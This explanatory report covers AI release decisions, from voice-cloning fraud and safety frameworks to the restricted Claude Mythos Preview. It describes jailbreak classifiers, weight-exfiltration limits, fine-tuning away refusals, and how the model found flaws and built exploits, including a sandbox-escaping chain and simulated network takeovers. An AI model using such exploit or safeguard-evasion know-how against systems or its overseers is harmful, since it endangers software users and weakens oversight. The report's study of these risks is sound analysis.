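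Researchers at Fudan University published Hallo, a downloadable talking-portrait model, in June 2024, two months after VASA-1, but it was far too slow for live use. In November, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) published code for *JoyVASA*, a system partly modelled on VASA-1. They took an existing open model for animating faces and used one graphics processor to train a second model that turns speech into movement. They had only 5,578 video clips, compared with Microsoft's roughly 500,000, and still listed real-time performance as future work. Fraudsters who wanted a live disguise had another option by August 2024, when Deep-Live-Cam became popular. This free program puts the face from a single photograph onto whoever is in front of the camera.

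On 15 February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that generated realistic videos of up to a minute from written descriptions. It gave access to artists and to testers who looked for misinformation, hateful content and bias, and said it would take safety measures before putting Sora into a product. That October, Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, gave three reasons for the wait: the model needed improvement, OpenAI had to deal with impersonation, and the company needed more computing power, which was unrelated to whether Sora was harmful.

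OpenAI released a faster version of Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December, 298 days after the preview, and at first let only a few of them upload pictures of people. Luma, a Californian start-up, had opened its video generator, Dream Machine, to everyone on 12 June. Its clips lasted about five seconds and were less consistent than OpenAI's best samples, but they were long enough for a fake scene on social media. The Chinese company Tencent published the weights of its video generator, HunyuanVideo, six days before Sora's release.

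| System | Announced | First rough substitute open to the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo | November 2016 | Jemine's code, June 2019 | 31 months |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 18 days |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | ElevenLabs | none |
| Sora | February 2024 | Dream Machine, June 2024 | 118 days |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs | none after the announcement |
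| VASA-1 | April 2024 | Hallo, June 2024 | about 2 months, longer for live video |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | ElevenLabs | none for ordinary cloning |

Nobody tested most of the pairs side by side, so these judgements are only about whether the tools were good enough for impersonation or fake footage. ElevenLabs may well have been worse than VALL-E 2 at copying a voice from three seconds of speech.

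### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician used ElevenLabs, which suspended the account. He told NBC News that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

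The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled on 8 February that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls covered AI-generated voices. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* describes the ruling as making such calls illegal. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he would not pay, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

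Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the call. The case is still good evidence that one company's decision to withhold a model doesn't prevent misuse when another company offers a similar one. OpenAI had not released its voice-cloning model to the public, so the magician used a comparable model from another company.

### Fraud

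Official fraud statistics don't reliably show whether a criminal used a cloned voice. The US Federal Trade Commission sorts reports by the story the criminal told, such as a relative in trouble or a call from the bank, not by how the criminal produced the voice. Victims usually can't tell whether the voice was cloned. Long before AI, criminals could fool a frightened grandparent over a bad phone line by pretending to be a relative, and people who have read about voice cloning may now suspect it whenever a caller sounds convincing.

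Reported losses to impostors of every kind rose about 13%, from $2.6 billion in 2022 to $2.95 billion in 2024, as voice cloning became cheap. That category is too broad to rule out a surge in fraud that used cloned voices. In 2022, people reported losing about $11 million to callers who posed as friends or relatives. If cloning had increased that figure tenfold, the total would have risen by less than 4%.

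The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI separately in its report on 2025, published in April 2026. It recorded about 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of all reported losses. Most of that money was lost to investment scams, which can use AI for fake celebrity videos, chatbots or well-written messages, so the figure is not an estimate of voice-clone fraud. It also misses victims who never noticed the AI and includes some who wrongly believed AI was involved.

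Surveys are poor evidence of how common AI voice scams are. In 2023 the security company McAfee reported that a quarter of the adults it surveyed in seven countries had experienced one or knew somebody who had. The respondents had no reliable way of knowing whether a voice was AI-generated, and McAfee sells protection against scams.

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. Police said everyone else on the call was fake, and that the criminals had apparently prepared the video in advance from public footage. If so, they did not need a live system like VASA-1. In 2025 someone impersonating US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least three foreign ministers and used a clone of his voice to leave messages for officials.

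Such fakes are hard to detect by ear. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London reported in 2025 that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real voices to be real people. The listeners did not know the speakers, so the study does not show how often a clone of a son's voice would fool his mother.

Political fakes have been common but have seldom clearly changed an election result. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost, but the race had been close, and nobody can separate the recording's effect from other causes. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 AI fakes that spread widely during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no good evidence that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University examined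 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive.

### Start-ups and mass products

Large companies could not keep voice cloning scarce because it was cheap to build. Microsoft trained VALL-E 2 on public audiobooks with 16 graphics processors of a type that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Training VASA-1 took about ten days on a workstation with four graphics processors. At a dollar per processor-hour, those 960 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 needed about 50 times as much money for one training run. Microsoft refused to release either of its models but published detailed descriptions of both methods, so the ideas were available to anyone.

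For Microsoft or Meta, a voice cloner was also a minor feature that could cause a major scandal, whereas for ElevenLabs it was the business, which investors valued at $11 billion in February 2026. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed, so a user could tick a box and upload a recording of somebody else.

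On casual misuse, a defender of withholding could reasonably reply that the large companies at least kept cloning out of products that hundreds of millions of people already used. A professional fraudster will pay $5 and learn to use a new website, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a teacher might not, and would probably try it if ChatGPT offered cloning. The many sexualised pictures people made with Grok suggest that this convenience matters a great deal.

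On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social app, which people downloaded a million times in less than five days. The app let users put a living person into a video only if that person had recorded their likeness and given permission. This rule did not cover historical figures, and users soon made so many insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI blocked his likeness in mid-October at his estate's request. NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false news claims, and it produced 16. Other video generators had been on sale for more than a year, but the app evidently attracted many people who had not used them. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, reportedly to use its computing power for other products.

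Keeping voice cloning out of mass-market products probably prevented some pranks and harassment, though nobody has measured how much. It offered little protection against organised fraud or a paid political operative. The companies also found ways to offer much of the benefit without letting users clone any voice they liked. In 2025, Microsoft began testing an interpreter for Teams meetings that translates what users say and speaks it in an imitation of their own voice, but doesn't let them upload a recording of someone else.

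## How withholding became written company policy, 2019 to 2025

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no written test for deciding which models were too dangerous to publish. Six years later, most of the leading American developers had one. The first rules after GPT-2 covered research papers and asked authors to think about harm. Later rules covered finished models. They mostly set out how to release a model safely and treated withholding it as the fallback.

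### Rules for research papers

Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce's researchers had consulted about CTRL, spent two years discussing publication with researchers and companies. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and make such discussion normal. Research managers should review consequences earlier in a project and praise people who point out risks. Conferences should check how seriously authors have considered harm, and a separate panel of experts should review papers that seem dangerous. The panel might suggest cutting some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

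Partnership on AI warned conferences not to reject papers merely for the risks their authors had disclosed, because authors would then hide the risks. It also found no consensus in the field. Some researchers thought they weren't responsible for the consequences of their work, and those who thought they were often disagreed about what to do.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already tried requiring all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors in effect declined to write one, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. Words like "positive" were more common than words like "negative". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

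Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 otherwise strong papers to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The advisers saw about one in 700 of the more than 9,400 papers NeurIPS received that year.

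The separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. On the new checklist, authors stated whether their paper discussed possible harm to society, and they could answer no without automatic rejection. ICML, another large conference, later introduced its own impact statement, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica, 2024). NeurIPS (2026) still uses a checklist, and under its ethics code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. But a company can announce a model on its own website without submitting a paper, so conference rules had little effect on the models that worried people most.

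### Test, protect, then release

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. It tells developers to ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, enforce the bans, test their models, document known weaknesses and share what they learn. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support.

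The advice gives no criteria for deciding when to keep a model private. It was also meant to help developers who publish weights, but several suggested enforcement methods, such as approving applications and watching for unusual activity, work only when the developer runs the servers. All three companies already worked that way, so signing required little change.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* is half right in arguing that gradual release did not catch on and that the industry chose to secure models and then ship them. OpenAI stopped publishing models one size at a time, but it still started with a few users and added more, as it had with GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. Testing before launch also took time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, and released the model in March 2023. Those seven months were slightly longer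 than the wait for a public copy of GPT-2, but OpenAI had announced no danger beforehand and there was no comparable controversy.

### How a framework turns a warning into a rule

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first of what people now call frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. A framework of this kind has four parts:

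- a capability threshold, which describes the dangerous ability
- a test of whether a model has reached it
- the safeguards required above the threshold
- a duty not to deploy the model, and sometimes not to go on training it, without those safeguards

The resulting rule is simple to write down:

release only if capability is below the threshold, or safeguards meet the standard for that threshold

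The developer no longer has to decide whether a model is "too dangerous" in general. It can also release a very capable model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had no obvious way to do this with GPT-2, since people would be able to download the model.

| Framework | First published | Dangers covered at first | Duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | weapons of mass destruction, AI acting on its own | add stricter safeguards or stop |
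| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | the same two, plus cyberattacks and persuasion | don't deploy a model still rated "high" after safeguards; don't develop one still rated "critical" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | keep a "high" model inside the company; stop developing a "critical" one |

Meta's "critical" level applied to a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company's public model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model would not be unique. A rival's release could therefore move a Meta model below the threshold even though the model itself had not changed. Total risk can keep growing in this way while every company follows its own policy.

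Governments helped to spread these documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. The thresholds were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its framework a week before it.

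### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included basic protection against theft and training models to refuse dangerous requests. The next level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

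Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company decided to activate its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, to be far enough below the threshold not to need them, but the model had improved on some weapons-related tests. The company therefore began preparing the safeguards for its next frontier model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before.

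These results did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's policy also required the stricter safeguards if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution and said that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

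The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards, because it believed an attacker would need help with many steps over a long time. It was not trying to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, searched past conversations for jailbreaks it had missed, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

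The other half of ASL-3 protects the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte. A thief who can send out 10 gigabytes a second needs less than two minutes to copy them. At 10 megabytes a second, copying takes about 28 hours, which gives the security staff a decent chance of noticing.

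Anthropic announced the protections on 22 May 2025, the day it released Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Nobody outside the company can identify a day when the rule kept the model from the public. Anthropic had started work on the safeguards early enough to have them ready, which is probably how such a rule should work. The case therefore did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model that it badly wanted to sell.

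Anthropic had also changed the standard eight days before the launch. Among insiders, ASL-3 security had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes. Anthropic called the revision minor, and stopping a skilled and trusted employee is very hard. Still, a company that writes its own standard and judges its own compliance can always pass by amending the standard first.

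The same log includes some earlier lapses. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

### The duty to stop gets weaker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and now places most of the stricter measures in the second group.

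Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons development, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. It makes no promise to wait if it is one of several companies in a careless race.

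Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company paused, it would fall behind and the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gives another reason, which the Opus 4 case illustrates. The company had expected to know clearly when a model crossed a threshold, so that it could tell governments a danger had arrived. But its models passed the quick biology tests and nobody could show that they would help a real attacker, while longer laboratory trials finished only after newer models had appeared.

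thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were kinder. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, in a footnote, for the case in which competitors did not take similar precautions. They add that costly duties gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would not keep, and they welcomed its new plan to publish regular reports on risk. But they also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a report that admits a high risk and then justifies release would have much less effect.

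The new version also removed references to cyber operations, which the old one had listed only as an ability under assessment. Two months later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

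OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. It allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion in the framework and left the subject to its other policies, although it had withheld GPT-2 because of the danger of mass-produced deception.

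### Two downloadable models in 2025

These frameworks suit hosted models best, because a developer can still improve their safeguards after release.

On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the following week's planned release of OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He had attributed a postponement in June to an unexpected research result. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, also on 11 July, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to wait too, but no public evidence shows that it did.

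OpenAI's researchers then altered the model as they feared a well-equipped attacker would, removing its tendency to refuse and training it further to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computers. Even the altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" threshold. In biology it was only slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI released the unaltered model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks late.

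This was a much better test than watching forums for misuse of GPT-2, because it measured, before release, what a determined person could do with the weights. It couldn't show what people who keep the weights will be able to do with them as training methods improve. But similar Chinese models were already available, so a longer delay would probably have prevented very little.

In February 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners published Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences much as a language model generates text. As a precaution, they had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and tests confirmed that the model handled such viruses poorly. They released the weights, the code and the training data together, so biologists got an open model for most purposes without a staged release.

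Other researchers later reported that further training could restore some of the ability lost by leaving out the data. That takes skill and computing power, so the omission probably does more to stop casual misuse than to stop a competent laboratory.

### What GPT-2 caused

All these rules were written after GPT-2, but several drew on earlier ideas. Partnership on AI acknowledges that its advice on peer review built on a proposal that computer scientists published in March 2018, almost eleven months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI's April 2018 charter already said that the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. The safety frameworks appeared more than four years after GPT-2 and dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and AI systems that act on their own. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before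 a summit in November 2023.

The best evidence that GPT-2's staged release had influence is in the publication debate. Partnership on AI cited the release and the NeurIPS statements as trials that showed growing interest in the subject. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, who handled the release for OpenAI, told the US Congress in June 2019 that it was a prototype for responsible norms. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

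Several people who had argued about GPT-2 took what they had learned into the companies that wrote the frameworks. Toby Shevlane, whose thesis examined the GPT-2 decision, went to Google DeepMind and in May 2023 led a paper that urged developers to test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide on release. Its co-authors included Clark and Allan Dafoe, who later helped introduce DeepMind's framework. Jan Leike worked on the 2021 study of impact statements and on OpenAI's 2022 account of misuse, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. These people might have written similar rules anyway, since many of them were worried about powerful AI before 2019.

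Copying between companies is easier to see. OpenAI adopted a framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months. Anthropic describes both as broadly similar to its own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. The documents resemble each other too closely for coincidence, although Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the leader and governments were also pressing companies to adopt frameworks.

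### The commercial explanation

Leading developers would probably have kept their best weights private even if nobody had worried about misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Partnership on AI had recommended reviewing research before publication, but a company can use the same review to guard its secrets.

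Some safeguards are equally hard to interpret because they also serve the company's commercial interests. Anthropic's controls on its model weights protect them from both terrorists and competitors. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for safety research, but found in 2022 that developers overwhelmingly preferred it. The company also found that limits meant to curb spam helped customers control their spending. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 are better evidence of concern about misuse, because they use extra computing power and sometimes block paying customers' legitimate requests.

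Commercial secrecy probably helps explain why OpenAI gave away gpt-oss but released the stronger GPT-5, two days later, only as a hosted model. It does not explain why OpenAI spent three weeks attacking gpt-oss before publishing it, or why Evo 2's developers left out viruses but gave everything else away.

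## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted in April 2026, released with safeguards in June

The public first heard of Claude Mythos in late March 2026, when reporters found draft material about it in a data store that Anthropic had accidentally left open. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so the company was not applying a written rule when it restricted the model.

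In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic judged that only the most skilled people could still beat AI models at finding software flaws and writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to take control of a system or damage it. In a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids could then become more frequent and more destructive.

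Anthropic could point to actual flaws, whereas OpenAI could only imagine how people might misuse GPT-2. Outsiders could check very few of these flaws, because more than 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on some of the unpatched flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, so Anthropic can release a report later and prove that it already had it in April.

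### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch. Nine were technology or security companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Amazon Web Services, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

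Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they were valued at the list price of its own product. They were most useful for finding flaws and drafting fixes, but the volunteers needed people to check and install those fixes.

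### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its authors did not intend. People find flaws by reading the code or by feeding the program strange input until it crashes. To do damage, an attacker then has to build an exploit, which is often harder. A flaw may corrupt only a few bytes of memory, and the attacker has to turn this into control of the machine despite the defences in modern software.

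A flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service uses, illustrates the difference. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that FFmpeg keeps a table of which section of the picture each small block belongs to. It marks blocks that have no section yet with the number 65,535. An ordinary frame has only a few sections, but if somebody makes a frame with 65,536, one section gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes unassigned blocks for part of that section and writes data in the wrong place. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

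The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check them and wrote a report. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers had separate copies of the model work on different files. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

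About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find ways of taking over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This supports withholding the model more directly than a record score does, because a restriction can delay people who could use an exploit but couldn't build one.

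Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these abilities. They came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic therefore could not easily leave the dangerous ability out. Evo 2's developers had tried to do that with their DNA model by omitting viruses from its training data.

### How much better it was

The clearest improvement was in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

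These are counts of successful attempts, not of different flaws. An attacker who takes over a browser's JavaScript engine usually must also escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. In another case, Mythos Preview did combine four browser flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects and roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-step scale, with the fifth step meaning complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

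CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old software flaws, separates the models less clearly. A model reads a description of a flaw and must write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if it doesn't also occur in the patched version. The Decoder reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI later used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which nearly halves the gap. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest achievable score, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts.

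The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network it had built, called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill.

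That was an early version of the model. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version had taken over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also took over a second network, which no earlier model had managed, in three of ten. But the institute had given the models initial access to both networks, nobody was defending them, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over the network of a small, poorly defended company once somebody had got it inside, but not how it would do against a bank with a security team.

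Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview's April score was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a three-month lead would be a noticeable jump.

Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill still had room for higher scores. It looked instead at the flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The number of serious ones was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer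 false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which was soon in short supply.

The evidence is therefore strongest for exploit building, the ability that worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that this ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release, and that they worried especially that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

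### What defenders found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

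Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but there are signs that they were fixing a lot. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release, and Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ the people who write their software, so they don't have to persuade outside developers to make repairs.

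Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published much more detailed numbers for them. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had carefully checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

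### What they repaired

Later counts show whether the maintainers caught up. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's May figures for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
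| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. Anthropic had sent well over half of the reports without an outside check, so some of the backlog may be false alarms. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's models, not only Mythos Preview. Neither point comes close to explaining why reports outnumbered patches by about seven to one.

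Aspen Digital (2026) also concludes that AI sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. (It overstates one number, describing all 1,587 real flaws as high or critical when Anthropic had confirmed only 1,094 of them as such.) It also cites two more general measures. For flaws that attackers are known to use, the median time to a complete fix had risen from 32 days to 43. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack using it had fallen below one day.

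*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that a published patch can help attackers by showing them what was wrong with the old version, which many people are still running. Releasing a fix therefore protects people who update quickly but may expose people who don't. The 629 patches in the November count are fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them.

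Companies can fix flaws quickly when they own the code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks, mostly in their own software. The comparison with open-source software is loose because nobody has said how serious those flaws were, but it suggests that open-source fixes were delayed by a shortage of maintainers rather than a lack of AI.

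### False alarms and the experience of curl

Outsiders have disputed how good the reports were. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic has since released more detail. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. The confirmed findings include flaws somebody else had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, no attacker could normally reach them.

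Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the published records nearly five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. The records listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 as fixed. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

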